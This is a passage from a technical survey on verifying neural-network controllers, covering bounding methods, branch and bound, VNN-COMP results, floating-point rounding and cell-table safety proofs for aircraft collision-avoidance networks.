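Here the v_i are fixed vectors, and the matrix P and vector q define the constraints on a = (a₁, …, a_k). Linear layers change only m and the v_i. The analysis can handle an unstable unit exactly by making two copies of the star, adding the constraint z ≥ 0 to one and z ≤ 0 to the other, and setting the unit's output to zero in the second copy. Each copy may split again at the next unstable unit, and Kochdumper and colleagues give a worst case of 2ᵛ sets for v neurons.

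The alternative is to keep one star and enclose relu in a triangle. The unit's output becomes a new variable y with the constraints y ≥ 0, y ≥ z and y ≤ λ(z − l). This triangle has half the area of the zonotope's band. For the running controller it gives

N(x) in −x ± (1 − |x|)/2.

The bound is exact at x = −1 and x = 1, has a gap of 1 at x = 0, and gives the exact range [−1, 1]. But finding l and u for a hidden unit now takes two linear programs, which grow as the analysis adds variables and constraints.

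The results for x in [−1, 1] are:

| Method | Range of relu(x) + relu(−x) | Bound on the controller | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| True values | [0, 1] | −x, range [−1, 1] | |
| Intervals | [0, 2] | [−1, 1] | About two evaluations |
| Zonotopes | [0, 1] | −x ± 0.5, range [−1.5, 1.5] | One matrix-vector product per generator and layer |
| Linear bounds, α = 0 | [0, 1] | −0.5x ± 0.5, range [−1, 1] | About one backward pass per hidden unit |
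| Star sets, triangle | [0, 1] | −x with a gap of 1 − abs(x), range [−1, 1] | Two linear programs per hidden unit |

### Splitting until the bounds are exact

When a bound is too loose, the analysis can split the region and bound each part separately. For relu(x) + relu(−x) on [−1, 1], splitting at 0 makes the interval bound exact. The second unit is always off on [0, 1] and the first is always off on [−1, 0], so the bound on each half is [0, 1], which is the true range. Zonotopes and linear bounds gain even more from this split, because no unstable unit is left and both return the exact function N(x) = −x on each half.

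The place of the cut matters, since after a cut at 0.5 the intervals still give [0, 1.5] on the left part. In higher dimensions the tool also has to choose which input to cut. The simple choice is the one with the longest side. α,β-CROWN, the verification tool that Li and colleagues describe, usually uses the linear bound a₁x₁ + … + a_n x_n + b instead and cuts the input with the largest |a_i|(u_i − l_i), which contributes most to the spread of the bound.

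Repeating this is called *branch and bound*. The tool bounds a region, discards it if the bound proves the property, and otherwise splits it and continues with the parts. With interval bounds, this can take very many cells. Proving N(x) + x ≤ 0.1 on [−1, 1], where the true value is always 0, requires cells no wider than 0.1, or 20 cells. Lowering the limit to 0.001 requires 2,000. Intervals cannot prove a limit of 0 with any number of cells, because on a cell [a, b] with a ≥ 0 they give an upper bound of b − a, which is always positive. Linear bounds prove all three limits after one split at 0.

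Splitting the input suits networks with few inputs, because the number of boxes grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Many controllers have few inputs, but image networks have thousands. For image networks, tools split on the hidden units instead, creating one branch where a unit is on and another where it is off. The splitting must end, because a linear program decides the query once every unit is fixed as on or off, but in the worst case the number of branches is exponential in the number of hidden units.

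Exact solvers differ mainly in how they avoid most of these branches.

- Reluplex extends the simplex method, a classical algorithm for linear programs. It first treats each unit's input and output as unrelated variables, then repairs the units that violate the relu rule one at a time. It splits on a unit only after repeated repairs have failed.
- ReluVal propagates intervals whose ends are linear formulas in the inputs, which preserves some of the shared dependence, and then bisects the inputs.
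- α,β-CROWN combines backward linear bounds with branch and bound. To use the assumption z ≥ 0 in a branch, it subtracts βz from the output F, with β ≥ 0. Since βz is not negative in that branch, a lower bound on F − βz is also a lower bound on F. The tool tunes β along with the slopes α.

According to Li and colleagues, α,β-CROWN usually starts by searching for a counterexample, using gradient descent from many starting points inside the region. If that fails, it computes bounds once without splitting the region, then begins branch and bound, processing tens of thousands of subregions at a time on the GPU. If time runs out, it returns "unknown", so an exact solver is exact only for queries that it finishes. When the solver stops early while computing an envelope, the bounds it has reached are still sound, but the envelope is wider than necessary.

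Most of these solvers answer yes-or-no queries, but an envelope consists of numerical limits. One can search for the tightest limit by repeatedly asking whether the output can exceed a trial value, halving the interval that contains the limit after each answer. Ten queries narrow the interval by a factor of about 1,000.

### Competition results in 2025 and 2026

Researchers compare these tools every year at VNN-COMP, the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) explain in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that all tools run on hardware of equal cost, and that teams choose their settings before the organisers publish the final test sets. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the best tools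 in both 2025 and 2026 combined linear bounds computed on a GPU with branch and bound.

The main track in 2026 had 13 tools and 3,373 queries. α,β-CROWN won and decided 3,164 queries, or 94 percent. Vibecheck came second with 3,108 and made no errors. Developers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding agent. PyRAT, a tool from the French research agency CEA that uses several kinds of zonotope, came third with 2,679.

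One benchmark consists of 186 queries about the 300-unit collision avoidance networks. The property being checked holds in 139 of them and fails in the other 47. When researchers first posed the queries, some took days and some never finished. In 2026, α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT each decided all 186, with a limit of 116 seconds per query. CORA, which uses zonotopes, decided 184, and nnenum, which uses star sets, decided 183.

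The same benchmark shows how much splitting helps. SuperSimple, which Ladner and colleagues describe as a deliberately minimal baseline, uses the same library of linear bounds as α,β-CROWN but never splits. It proved 54 of the 139 true properties, while Agate, which combined plain intervals with input splitting, proved 85. On these small networks with five inputs, crude bounds on many small boxes thus did better than tighter bounds on one large box.

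Two other benchmarks contain queries similar to those used to establish an envelope. In LinearizeNN, the controller of a taxiing aircraft must stay within a given margin of a linear model, and it does so in 59 of the 60 queries. α,β-CROWN decided all 60, while SuperSimple proved only 14. The cersyve benchmark covers whole state spaces with two to six variables, and its networks include both the plant and the controller. Three tools decided all 12 of its queries, while SuperSimple proved none of the six true properties.

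Verifiers can handle larger networks when the input regions are small. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of an image classifier with 138 million parameters, where each property concerned small changes to one picture. Difficulty depends on more than size. Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 queries about image networks trained to be easy to verify. With a limit of 1,000 seconds, it left 2,994 undecided. He selected 60 queries of varying difficulty for the competition, and the best tool decided 38.

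Implementations also contain errors. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect. α,β-CROWN and CORA each had one, nnenum had 58 and NeuralSAT had 94. Agate had 955, because a late bug spoiled its counterexamples. A false counterexample wastes some of an engineer's time, but a false "holds" can invalidate the safety proof.

A tool loses points for a false "holds" only if another tool finds a valid counterexample, so the scoring does not catch every one. SobolBox infers output ranges from samples and local searches, a method its developer calls unsound. It answered all 60 LinearizeNN queries correctly but gave two wrong answers on a benchmark of image generators. The organisers also include tests with known answers. One consists of 100 networks that encode 3-SAT formulas, half of them satisfiable. Another contains hidden counterexamples that the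 usual searches tend to miss, and α,β-CROWN made its one error there. Eventually, the organisers want tools to accompany every "holds" with a proof that a simpler program could check.

### Rounding

All the bounds above assume exact real arithmetic, but computers round. Single-precision arithmetic, the usual format for running networks, stores 24 binary digits per number. In exact arithmetic, a network that computes relu(x + 16,777,216) − 16,777,216, where the constant is 2²⁴, outputs x for every x in [0, 1]. In single precision, 16,777,217 has no representation, so x + 16,777,216 rounds to 16,777,216 for every x in the interval, and the output is 0. A proof in exact arithmetic that the output at x = 1 is at least 0.9 therefore doesn't hold for the network when it runs in single precision.

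Attackers can exploit this effect. In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (2021), Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues built networks whose true robustness differed greatly from what an exact verifier computed. They also showed how to insert a backdoor into any network without the verifier detecting it. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2021), Jia and Rinard attacked an ordinary pretrained network. They searched systematically and found inputs that violated robustness properties an exact verifier had certified.

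A verifier can account for its own rounding errors with *outward rounding*. After each operation, the tool rounds the lower bound down and the upper bound up to the nearest number the computer can store. With three decimal digits, 1/3 becomes the interval [0.333, 0.334]. The interval is slightly wider than it would be in exact arithmetic, but it always contains the exact result. PyRAT's developers state that the tool is sound for floating-point arithmetic when it runs on an ordinary processor. Xie and Alanwar computed their bounds in double precision and checked most of the reported ones again with outward rounding.

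These certificates apply to the network in real arithmetic, not to the single-precision copy in use. Outward rounding accounts for the verifier's rounding errors, but not for those in the deployed network. If the verifier rounds outward to the deployed precision after each operation, its intervals cover both, provided that the network performs the same operations in the same order. GPU libraries often add numbers in a different order, which can change the last digits of the result.

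The competition has the same problem with counterexamples. Earlier editions accepted counterexamples that missed the stated limits by a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property, another could report a violation, and both could be counted correct. Since 2026, the input has to satisfy the specification exactly, and the organisers run the network on it in a fixed software environment. If the output misses the limit by at most 10⁻⁴, the tool keeps its points, but the counterexample does not refute another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that their reference run also rounds, so in cases very close to a limit the answer depends on the implementation.

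A practical way for an envelope to account for rounding is to widen every E(c) by a bound on the deployed network's rounding error. If that bound were 10⁻⁴ in each direction, the running example's state interval would gain 10⁻⁴ in width at each step, because the plant halves the control input. The example's true loop halves distances, so the total extra width would never exceed 0.0002. In a loop that multiplies distances by 1.1 at each step, it would reach about 0.12 after 50 steps.

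## Tabulating the possible outputs cell by cell

The simplest envelope is a table with one row per cell, listing every output the network can produce somewhere in that cell. It is a *range envelope* because each cell has one fixed set of outputs, regardless of the exact state within it. In 2019 Julian and Kochenderfer based safety proofs on such tables for networks that choose from a short list of actions. They analyse the network and the plant separately, so any sound verifier can fill in the table.

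### The algorithm

The method starts from a division of the state space into cells, a set C₀ of cells that covers the start set, and a list of unsafe cells.

1. For each cell c and each action a, ask a verifier whether the network can choose a anywhere in c. The actions for which the answer is yes form E(c).
2. For each cell c in C_t and each action in E(c), compute a region that contains every state the plant can be in one control step later.
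3. Let C_{t+1} be the set of all cells that overlap one of these regions.
4. If C_{t+1} contains an unsafe cell, stop without a proof. If C_{t+1} equals C_t, stop with a proof. Otherwise return to step 2.

The networks score each action and choose the one with the best score, so the query in step 1 is whether action a scores best in some state in cell c. The verifier has to answer each query only once because later rounds reuse the answers. If disturbances affect the plant, the regions in step 2 must be large enough to include their effects.

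The published pseudocode returns "unsafe" when the set touches an unsafe cell, but the violation may be spurious, so the result means only that safety was not proved.

### Why a fixed point covers all later time

Suppose C_{t+1} = C_t. The algorithm computes each set from the previous one by the same rule, so every later set also equals C_t. Every state that the real closed loop can reach from step t onwards therefore lies in C_t, which contains no unsafe cell. The algorithm has already checked the earlier steps, so the proof covers all time steps. C_t is an *inductive invariant*, a set of states that the closed loop cannot leave once inside.

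The rule must be the same at every step from then on. In the aircraft systems below, one state variable counts down to zero, so the argument applies only after the countdown ends.

There are only finitely many sets of cells, so the sequence must eventually repeat, but it may cycle through several sets instead of reaching a fixed point. If all the sets in the cycle are safe, the proof still works, because every later state lies in one of them. Julian and Kochenderfer advise checking for such cycles, although all their collision avoidance runs converged to a single set.

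### The running example

The controller in the running example returns a number, so E(c) is an interval instead of a list of actions. With the single cell [−1, 1], the outputs also lie in [−1, 1]. The bound on the state grows from 1 to 1.5, as before, because the table does not record which state produces which output.

Splitting the cell at 0 gives two rows:

- On [0, 1] the outputs lie in [−1, 0], so the next state lies in [−0.5, 1].
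- On [−1, 0] the outputs lie in [0, 1], so the next state lies in [−1, 0.5].

Both results lie inside [−1, 1], so C₁ equals C₀ and the algorithm stops after one step. The loop therefore stays in [−1, 1] for all time. The proof needs little more than the sign of the output in each cell.

Proving that the state shrinks takes more cells. With 20 cells of width 0.1, the set contracts to [−0.6, 0.6], then to [−0.4, 0.4], [−0.3, 0.3] and [−0.2, 0.2], where it stops. (A region that only touches a cell's edge does not add that cell, because the neighboring cell already contains the edge.) In the cell [0.1, 0.2] the outputs lie in [−0.2, −0.1], so the next state lies in [0, 0.15], which overlaps the same cell. The cell therefore stays in the set, although the real state leaves the cell after at most one step. Cells of width 0.01 shrink the final interval to [−0.02, 0.02], but no finite grid proves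 that the state converges to 0.

### Mountain car

The mountain car proof has to show progress of this kind, because the car must reach the top of the hill from every starting state. Its position p lies between −1.2 and 0.6 and its velocity v between −0.07 and 0.07. The plant is

p⁺ = p + v

v⁺ = v + 0.0015(u + d) − 0.0025 cos(3p),

where u is −1, 0 or 1 and d is a disturbance. Gravity can change the velocity by up to 0.0025 per step and the engine by only 0.0015. C₀ contains every cell, and the proof succeeds if only cells at the goal, p = 0.6, remain.

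A cell that overlaps its own successors would stay in the set forever, so Julian and Kochenderfer kept dividing such cells until they no longer reached themselves. Most of the extra cells are at low speeds, where the position hardly changes in one step, near the bottom of the valley, where gravity has little effect, and around p = 0.4, where the engine is only just strong enough to push the car uphill. With larger cells there, the analysis would show the car stuck on the slope.

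The final grid has 341,523 cells. On one processor, ReluVal filled in the table in 73 seconds, while Reluplex took 57,360 seconds, or almost 16 hours. The test with 100 random samples per cell took 173 seconds and missed one action. Reluplex listed three actions too many because its numerical tolerance let it accept inputs just outside the cell.

The complete table has 2,604 more cell-action pairs than cells, so at least 99.2 percent of the cells have only one possible action. The table over-approximates the network only in the few cells that straddle a boundary between actions.

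For the plant, Julian and Kochenderfer compute bounds on p⁺, v⁺ and the difference v⁺ − p⁺. Bounds on p⁺ and v⁺ alone would give a rectangle, which does not account for the dependence of both on the old velocity. That velocity cancels in the difference, so the third pair of bounds cuts off two corners of the rectangle. Computing the reachable sets then took a couple of seconds. Without disturbances, only goal cells remained at the end.

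### VerticalCAS

VerticalCAS, the open-source system modelled on ACAS X, advises a pilot to climb or descend. Its inputs are the other aircraft's relative altitude, the vertical speeds of both aircraft, the seconds until they lose horizontal separation, and the previous advisory. Every second it issues one of nine advisories: "clear of conflict", "do not climb", "do not descend", or one of six instructions to climb or descend at a minimum rate. It uses a separate network for each previous advisory. For the proof, Julian and Kochenderfer assumed the other aircraft flies level, which leaves three numerical inputs.

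They divided altitude into 380 segments, the aircraft's own vertical speed into 43 and the 40-second countdown into 40, which gave 653,600 cells. The altitude segments are narrowest where the two aircraft are close. Checking nine advisories in every cell for nine networks took 52.5 million queries, which ReluVal answered in 5.54 CPU-hours. For an earlier version of the system, Reluplex needed 175 CPU-hours for 32.8 million queries, or about 50 times as long per query, even though the networks were slightly smaller.

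The plant model needs firm limits on how the pilot responds. The training model used probabilities, so it could include unlikely accelerations with little effect on the result. A reachability proof must rule out every collision, however improbable, so Julian and Kochenderfer started from narrower limits and widened them by a tolerance δ. At δ = 0, the pilot accelerates at exactly 12.2 feet per second squared after an ordinary climb or descend advisory and at 13.4 after a strengthened one. After "clear of conflict", the pilot may accelerate at up to 3 in either direction.

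As with the mountain car, a combination of variables tightens the regions. Let h be the intruder's relative altitude and v the aircraft's own vertical speed. An acceleration a for one second gives h⁺ = h − v − 0.5a and v⁺ = v + a, so

2h⁺ + v⁺ = 2h − v.

The acceleration has disappeared, so this bound is equally tight for every pilot response.

The analysis starts with every cell at 40 seconds. At each step it also adds the cells at the upper and lower altitude limits, because an intruder can arrive from above or below later in the countdown. It continues after the countdown reaches zero, since the intruder may then be flying alongside in the same direction. With δ = 0, the set stopped changing 29 seconds later and contained no collision cell, which proves safety for all time under this model. The smallest vertical separation still possible depends on the tolerance:

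| Tolerance δ (ft/s²) | Separation when the countdown ends (ft) | Separation after convergence (ft) | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 390 | 530 | Yes |
| 2 | 215 | 510 | Yes |
| 4 | 113 | 420 | Yes |
| 5 | 101 | 420 | Yes |
| 6 | 12 | none | No |

The limit is 100 feet, so the proof at δ = 5 succeeds by a single foot.

### HorizontalCAS

HorizontalCAS advises turns instead of climbs. Its five advisories are "clear of conflict" and weak or strong turns to the left or right. The state consists of the distance and direction to the intruder, the intruder's relative heading, both speeds, the time until vertical separation is lost, and the previous advisory. Forty networks cover the combinations of five previous advisories and eight values of the time until vertical separation is lost. They take up 442 kilobytes, compared with 40.6 megabytes for the original table, and their advisory matches the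 table's 97.9 percent of the time.

The plant is harder to bound than the vertical one because turning makes the motion nonlinear. The bounds were so loose in terms of distance and angle that Julian and Kochenderfer trained the networks on x and y coordinates instead. They also fixed the speeds at 200 feet per second for the aircraft and 185 for the intruder. Even so, the grid has 74.1 million cells, and filling in the table took 14.8 billion queries and 227 CPU-hours.

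If the intruder flies straight and the aircraft turns at exactly the assumed rates, the two stay at least 1,046 feet apart horizontally, more than twice the required 500. The set converged 115 seconds after the end of the countdown. When the turn rates could differ even slightly from the assumed ones, a collision became reachable in the analysis. Julian and Kochenderfer then lowered the penalty for alerting in the optimisation that produces the training data, and retrained the networks. The new networks alert more often, and the proof holds for turn rates within 0.2 degrees per second of the assumed values.

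The proof also depends on how early the system can act. Julian and Kochenderfer started the analysis with intruders far enough away that the aircraft could fly straight ahead for a given time and still keep 2,000 feet of separation. The proof succeeded when that time was 24 seconds and failed when it was 20. They also note that, however small the cells, no advisory can guarantee safety if the intruder can manoeuvre at least as well as the aircraft, because the intruder can then chase the aircraft into a collision.

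### Late pilots and inaccurate sensors

To model pilots taking up to three seconds to respond, Julian and Kochenderfer let the pilot follow any of the last three advisories and recorded them along with each reachable cell. With this change, VerticalCAS could reach a collision even at δ = 0. For example, if the intruder is slightly above, the network may advise a descent while the pilot is still following an older advisory to climb. The aircraft then passes above the intruder, so the network changes its advice to "climb" just as the pilot begins to descend. This cycle can repeat until the aircraft collide.

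An extra rule outside the network removed the problem by keeping the previous advisory when the network would reverse direction a second time. After Julian and Kochenderfer added the number of reversals to the recorded history, the analysis no longer reached a collision. The method can therefore cover both a network and the ordinary program logic around it, but this requires tracking more information per cell.

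They also tested HorizontalCAS with position errors of up to 5 percent of the distance to the intruder. With such errors, the network may receive a measurement from outside the cell that contains the true state. They therefore enlarged each cell by the possible error before querying ReluVal, which made it about a hundred times slower. The proof failed because many cells now permitted both a strong left and a strong right turn, whatever the previous advisory had been.

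In such cells, the envelope loop can alternate between left and right turns every second, so the aircraft flies almost straight towards the intruder. The network may never alternate like this, but the table does not record which measurements lead to which turn, so the analysis cannot exclude it. Julian and Kochenderfer expect that a heavier penalty on reversals, or the rule that worked for VerticalCAS, would solve the problem, but they prove neither.

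### Small unmanned aircraft

In *Towards Verification of Neural Networks for Small Unmanned Aircraft Collision Avoidance* (2020), Irfan, Julian and colleagues applied the method to a prototype of ACAS sXu, the member of the ACAS X family for small drones. Fifty networks totalling 792 kilobytes replaced the prototype's two-gigabyte table for horizontal manoeuvres. The aircraft's speed was fixed at 186 feet per second and the intruder's at 142.

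On a grid of 6.86 million cells, the analysis was inconclusive. On a finer grid of 34.6 million, it proved a horizontal separation of 1,000 feet. Although the finer grid has five times as many cells, the average verification time per network rose only from about three hours to four, because ReluVal is faster on small regions. Computing the reachable sets still takes more computation with smaller cells, and halving the cell width in all three dimensions multiplies the number of cells by eight.

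Irfan and colleagues ran the same analysis on the original table, choosing the advisory of the nearest table entry. The separations they could prove were:

| Turn-rate tolerance (°/s) | Networks (ft) | Original table (ft) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 781 |
| 0.1 | 819 | 410 |
| 0.2 | 475 | 280 |

At a tolerance of 0.1, the proof succeeds for the networks but not for the table they imitate. These figures show that a network's departures from its training table need not make it less safe. They do not establish that the networks are safer, because they are only lower bounds on the true separation. In a separate check of sampled regions where all table entries agree, one network gave the expected advisory in only 67 percent of the volume, but the closed loop still passed.

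*Safety nets* are instead designed to match the table exactly. In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) use a small lookup table to store every input for which the network gives the wrong advisory. The system checks this lookup table before using the network, which guarantees the correct advisory at every point of the original grid. They tested the design on VerticalCAS and HorizontalCAS, where the networks had to represent at least 97 percent of the entries correctly to keep the total size low. An earlier safety net used verifiers to compare the network with the original table throughout 304,000 boxes, so its guarantee also covers the states between grid points. Both versions still need a closed-loop analysis to prove that the original table's advisories keep the aircraft apart.

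### Cells multiply with each variable

The aircraft proofs fix both speeds because every additional state variable multiplies the number of cells. The ACAS sXu table covers 6 speeds for the aircraft and 12 for the intruder. Repeating the fine-grid analysis for all 72 pairs would take about 2.5 billion cells and still not cover the speeds in between. The survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) identifies this combinatorial explosion as a limit on the practical use of discrete abstractions in general.

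Letting an algorithm choose the cell sizes reduces the number of cells. In *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers*, Sydney Katz and colleagues (2021) start with one cell for the whole state space and split any cell in which the network can choose more than one action, down to a minimum size. Before calling the verifier, the algorithm evaluates the network at the cell's corners. If the network chooses different actions at different corners, the algorithm skips the verifier and splits the cell only in the dimensions along which the action changes. For VerticalCAS with a climbing or descending intruder, the algorithm took 656 seconds, compared with an estimated 16,000 for a uniform grid of the smallest cells.

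The saving depends on the network choosing the same action over large areas, and Katz and colleagues do not expect the method to scale to image inputs. *Failing with Grace* (2021), which deals with robot controllers, instead splits only the cells from which the robot could leave the safe set.

### Probabilities instead of a yes or no

Katz and colleagues also replaced the yes-or-no result with a bound on the probability of a collision. For each action, the plant now has several possible outcomes i with probabilities pᵢ, and Cᵢ is the set of cells that outcome i can lead to. The bound P(c) is 1 for unsafe cells, and for all others

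P(c) = max over a in E(c) of Σᵢ pᵢ · (max over c′ in Cᵢ of P(c′)).

The outer maximum selects the worst action the table permits, and the inner maximum selects the worst cell each outcome can reach. Repeating the calculation until the values converge gives an upper bound on the true probability.

Each maximum is a source of error, one because it treats every action in E(c) as possible throughout c, and the other because it moves the whole cell to its worst successor. In a simplified version of VerticalCAS, splitting cells by action alone gave a useless bound of 1. Splitting cells whose successors had very different probabilities reduced the bound to 0.0305, and extra splits in cells with several actions then reduced it only to 0.0268. Most of the remaining error therefore came from the step between cells, which a more precise network verifier would not have reduced.

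For the full system, the worst bound 40 seconds before the loss of horizontal separation was 0.0605. The calculation took about ten days on nine processor cores. The bound depends on deliberately pessimistic assumptions about the pilot, who responds a second late and, after any advisory other than "clear of conflict", accelerates in the wrong direction 20 percent of the time. *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) extends the idea to controllers that choose actions at random, by storing a lower and an upper bound on the probability of each action instead of a list of possible actions.

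### States that creep from cell to cell

Moving states to whole cells is most harmful when the plant changes little in one control step. Cai, Fan and Bak (2024), in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, studied a car that must brake for a stationary obstacle, and used a second network to generate the camera images. They divided distances up to 60 metres and speeds up to 30 metres per second into 100 segments each, so each cell covers 0.6 metres of distance.

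In the slowest cells, the car moves at most 0.3 metres per second, or 1.5 centimetres in a control step of 0.05 seconds. A car at the edge of its cell nearest the obstacle can just enter the next cell. The analysis then allows for the car being anywhere in that cell, including at the edge nearest the obstacle, so one step later it could be in the cell after that. In the envelope loop, the car can therefore advance 0.6 metres per step, or 12 metres per second. With this method, Cai and colleagues could not prove any cell safe, even for a car almost stationary and nearly 60 metres from the obstacle.

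They reduced the error by unrolling two or three control steps at a time and returning to whole cells only at the end. With two steps, they proved 384 of the 10,000 cells safe, and with three steps, 2,669. The car had crashed in simulations from another 3,463 cells, which left 3,868 undecided. Verifying more than three steps at a time took too long. Running the controller at 5 readings per second instead of 20 made it slightly worse at braking, but reduced the undecided share from 38.7 to 3.5 percent because the car moved further in each step.

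On an aircraft taxiing task, the original method gave a final reachable set of 661 cells. Also tracking how the output depends on the state reduced this to 383 cells, and unrolling two steps as well reduced it to 240.

Siefert, Bird and colleagues (2023), in *Reachability Analysis Using Hybrid Zonotopes and Functional Decomposition*, used a hybrid zonotope instead of a grid to describe how VerticalCAS moves from one state to the next. A hybrid zonotope is a zonotope in which some variables can only be −1 or 1, so a single description can cover many separate pieces. They first showed that only four of the nine advisories can occur in the region they studied, which let them leave out five networks. They built the hybrid zonotope in 2.8 seconds and refuted a benchmark safety condition for VerticalCAS in another 0.8 seconds.

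In 2026, Akinwande and colleagues returned to the 3,868 undecided cells of the braking system. Their tool analyses the network and the plant together and can preserve the dependence between states across control steps. A calculation about the plant alone can decide some cells. If drag would stop the car before the obstacle even without braking, the cell is safe whatever the network does.

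## Controllers built so that their cell table is exact

Julian and Kochenderfer's tables list several actions for any cell in which the network's choice changes. Engineers can avoid this by making the controller constant on each cell. Each row then holds a single output, which they can find by running the network once on any state in the cell, without bounding the network over a region. The controller can be an already trained network with rounded inputs, or a network trained to control the plant from cells instead of exact states.

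In the running example, divide [−1, 1] into 20 cells of width 0.1 and replace x with the midpoint m of its cell before it enters the network. The output is then −m throughout the cell, and the loop becomes

x⁺ = x − 0.5m.

Each cell keeps its width of 0.1 in one step, while the range envelope stretches it to 0.15. An analysis that cuts each set at the cell borders and moves the pieces separately finds the exact reachable sets. The largest possible distance from 0 falls from 1 to 0.525, then to 0.275, 0.15, 0.075, 0.05 and finally 0.025, where it stays. The range envelope on the same grid stopped at 0.2, and would stop at 0.1 if it kept track of partly filled cells.

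But rounding changes the controller. The original loop stays at 0 once it gets there, while the rounded one alternates forever between 0 and −0.025. A proof about the rounded loop applies to a real machine only if that machine rounds its inputs the same way.

### Searching backwards from collisions

In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) used rounding to analyse ACAS Xu, the ACAS X variant for unmanned aircraft. Its prototype consists of 45 networks with 300 hidden units each, the same networks on which Reluplex proved open-loop properties. They asked whether these networks prevent collisions over a whole encounter.

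They made favourable assumptions: perfect sensors, constant speeds, an intruder that flies straight, and an aircraft that follows every turn advisory exactly and at once. They also checked for collisions only once per second. A system that fails under these conditions has little chance of being safe under harder ones. The search runs backwards in time:

1. Divide the collision states into small sets by position, heading and speeds, and pair each set with the advisory that came just before.
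2. Compute all states the aircraft could have been in one second earlier under that advisory. The plant is linear for a fixed turn rate, so this set is exact.
3. List the cells that overlap this set and run the networks once on each. Keep only the cells where a network issues the assumed advisory.
4. Repeat from the states that remain. If none remain, no collision can arise this way. If the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, where the system starts to operate, the search has found a path from a permitted start to a collision.

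Rounding makes the third step easy because a limited number of ordinary network runs is enough to determine which inputs lead to a given advisory. Without rounding, one would have to find every such input across the network's whole input range, and those inputs can form a very complicated set.

The first attempt covered all speeds in the system's operating range and divided the collision states into 1,267,200 sets. It usually found a collision within a minute. Bak and Tran replayed the collisions on the original networks without rounding, and the aircraft still collided. In one case the aircraft was already moving away from the intruder's path when the system turned it back into danger.

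A replayed collision is a real fault of the original system under the stated assumptions. A "safe" result holds only for the rounded system, so the original may still be unsafe. Bak and Tran prove that repeatedly halving the cell sizes eventually gives either a safety proof for the rounded system or a collision in the original one.

They proved the rounded system safe when the aircraft flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. The proof took 32 minutes and 3.7 million cases. When they checked speeds from 950 to 1,000 feet per second, they found a real collision at 964.

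Random simulation missed such cases. In 150 million simulated encounters at equal altitude, the aircraft never collided at more than 452 feet per second, while the backward search found a collision at 882. With the two speeds fixed as in the HorizontalCAS study, the search proved the rounded ACAS Xu system safe in 61 seconds on a machine with 128 virtual processors, or about 2 processor-hours. The HorizontalCAS table took 227 processor-hours for smaller networks, but it describes networks without rounding.

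### Training on cells

A network trained on exact states may perform worse on rounded ones. If states are also rounded during training, the learning algorithm can adapt to the rounding. *Trainify* (Jin, Tian and colleagues, 2022) gives the network the lower and upper bounds of the current cell instead of the state itself. For the mountain car, the network therefore has four inputs instead of two.

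The method starts with large cells, trains the network, and checks the resulting table against requirements such as "the car eventually reaches the hilltop". If a requirement fails in some cell, the method splits that cell along the variables in the requirement and continues training. It does not check whether the counterexample is spurious, so some splits are unnecessary and add rounds of training.

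Trainify produced controllers that met every requirement on six standard control tasks. Control quality was measured by *reward*, the score that training is designed to maximise. In ten comparisons with conventional training, Trainify's controllers earned a higher reward in four, the same in four and a lower one in two. *Reinfier and Reintrainer* (2024), which presents a competing method, acknowledges that Trainify's verification should be faster because Trainify treats the network as a black box. But Trainify needed more training steps than the competing method on most tasks.

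In *Taming Reachability Analysis of DNN-Controlled Systems via Abstraction-Based Training*, Tian, Zhi and colleagues (2022) instead choose the grid once, before training. Their tool, BBReach, cuts each reachable box at the cell borders, runs the network once for each piece, and moves the pieces through the plant. It then merges neighbouring boxes to limit their number. The network adds no error, though the plant and the merging still do.

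With a conventional network, that error can grow quickly. In one task with two state variables, the verification tool POLAR bounded the network's output to within ±0.98 at the third step and to within ±4.47 at the fourth. On the same task, BBReach proved that the system reaches its goal safely, while POLAR and a similar tool, Verisig 2.0, could not. The tools analysed different networks, because BBReach requires one trained on cells. Across seven tasks with two to six state variables, networks trained on cells earned similar rewards to conventional ones and took at most 8 seconds longer to train.

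The output does not have to be constant in each cell. Tian, Zhi and colleagues (2023), in *Boosting Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning via Piece-wise Linear Decision Neural Networks*, train a network that reads the cell and returns the coefficients of a linear function,

u = b + c₁x₁ + … + c_n x_n,

which the controller then applies to the exact state. The table remains exact, with one linear function per row. In the running example, a single cell with b = 0 and c₁ = −1 reproduces the original controller.

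Linear functions need far fewer cells to reach the same reward. The times below are for verifying the linear version with their tool, LinCon:

| Task | State variables | Cells with constant outputs | Cells with linear outputs | Verification time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2.1–2.6 s |
| B2 | 2 | 100 | 4 | 0.6 s |
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 4 | 254 | 16 | 151 s |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 412 | 1 | 1,054 s |

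For the quadrotor, LinCon covered 15 control steps, while POLAR and Verisig 2.0 covered only two steps of a conventional network in two hours. But the trained controller has only one cell, so it is an ordinary linear controller. The result therefore shows that the quadrotor task does not need a complicated controller, but it provides little evidence of how well the method handles many cells in 12 dimensions.

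### Controllers made of lookup tables

*Differentiable Weightless Controllers* (Kresse and Lampert, 2025) replaces the network's multiplications with Boolean logic. The controller compares each input with a list of thresholds, usually 63, and writes a 1 for every threshold the input has reached and a 0 for the others. Two layers of small lookup tables then process these bits. Each table reads six bits and returns one, so it stores 64 answers, one for each combination. The standard version has 1,024 tables per layer. To set each control command, the controller counts the ones in a group of final bits and converts the count into the command's value.

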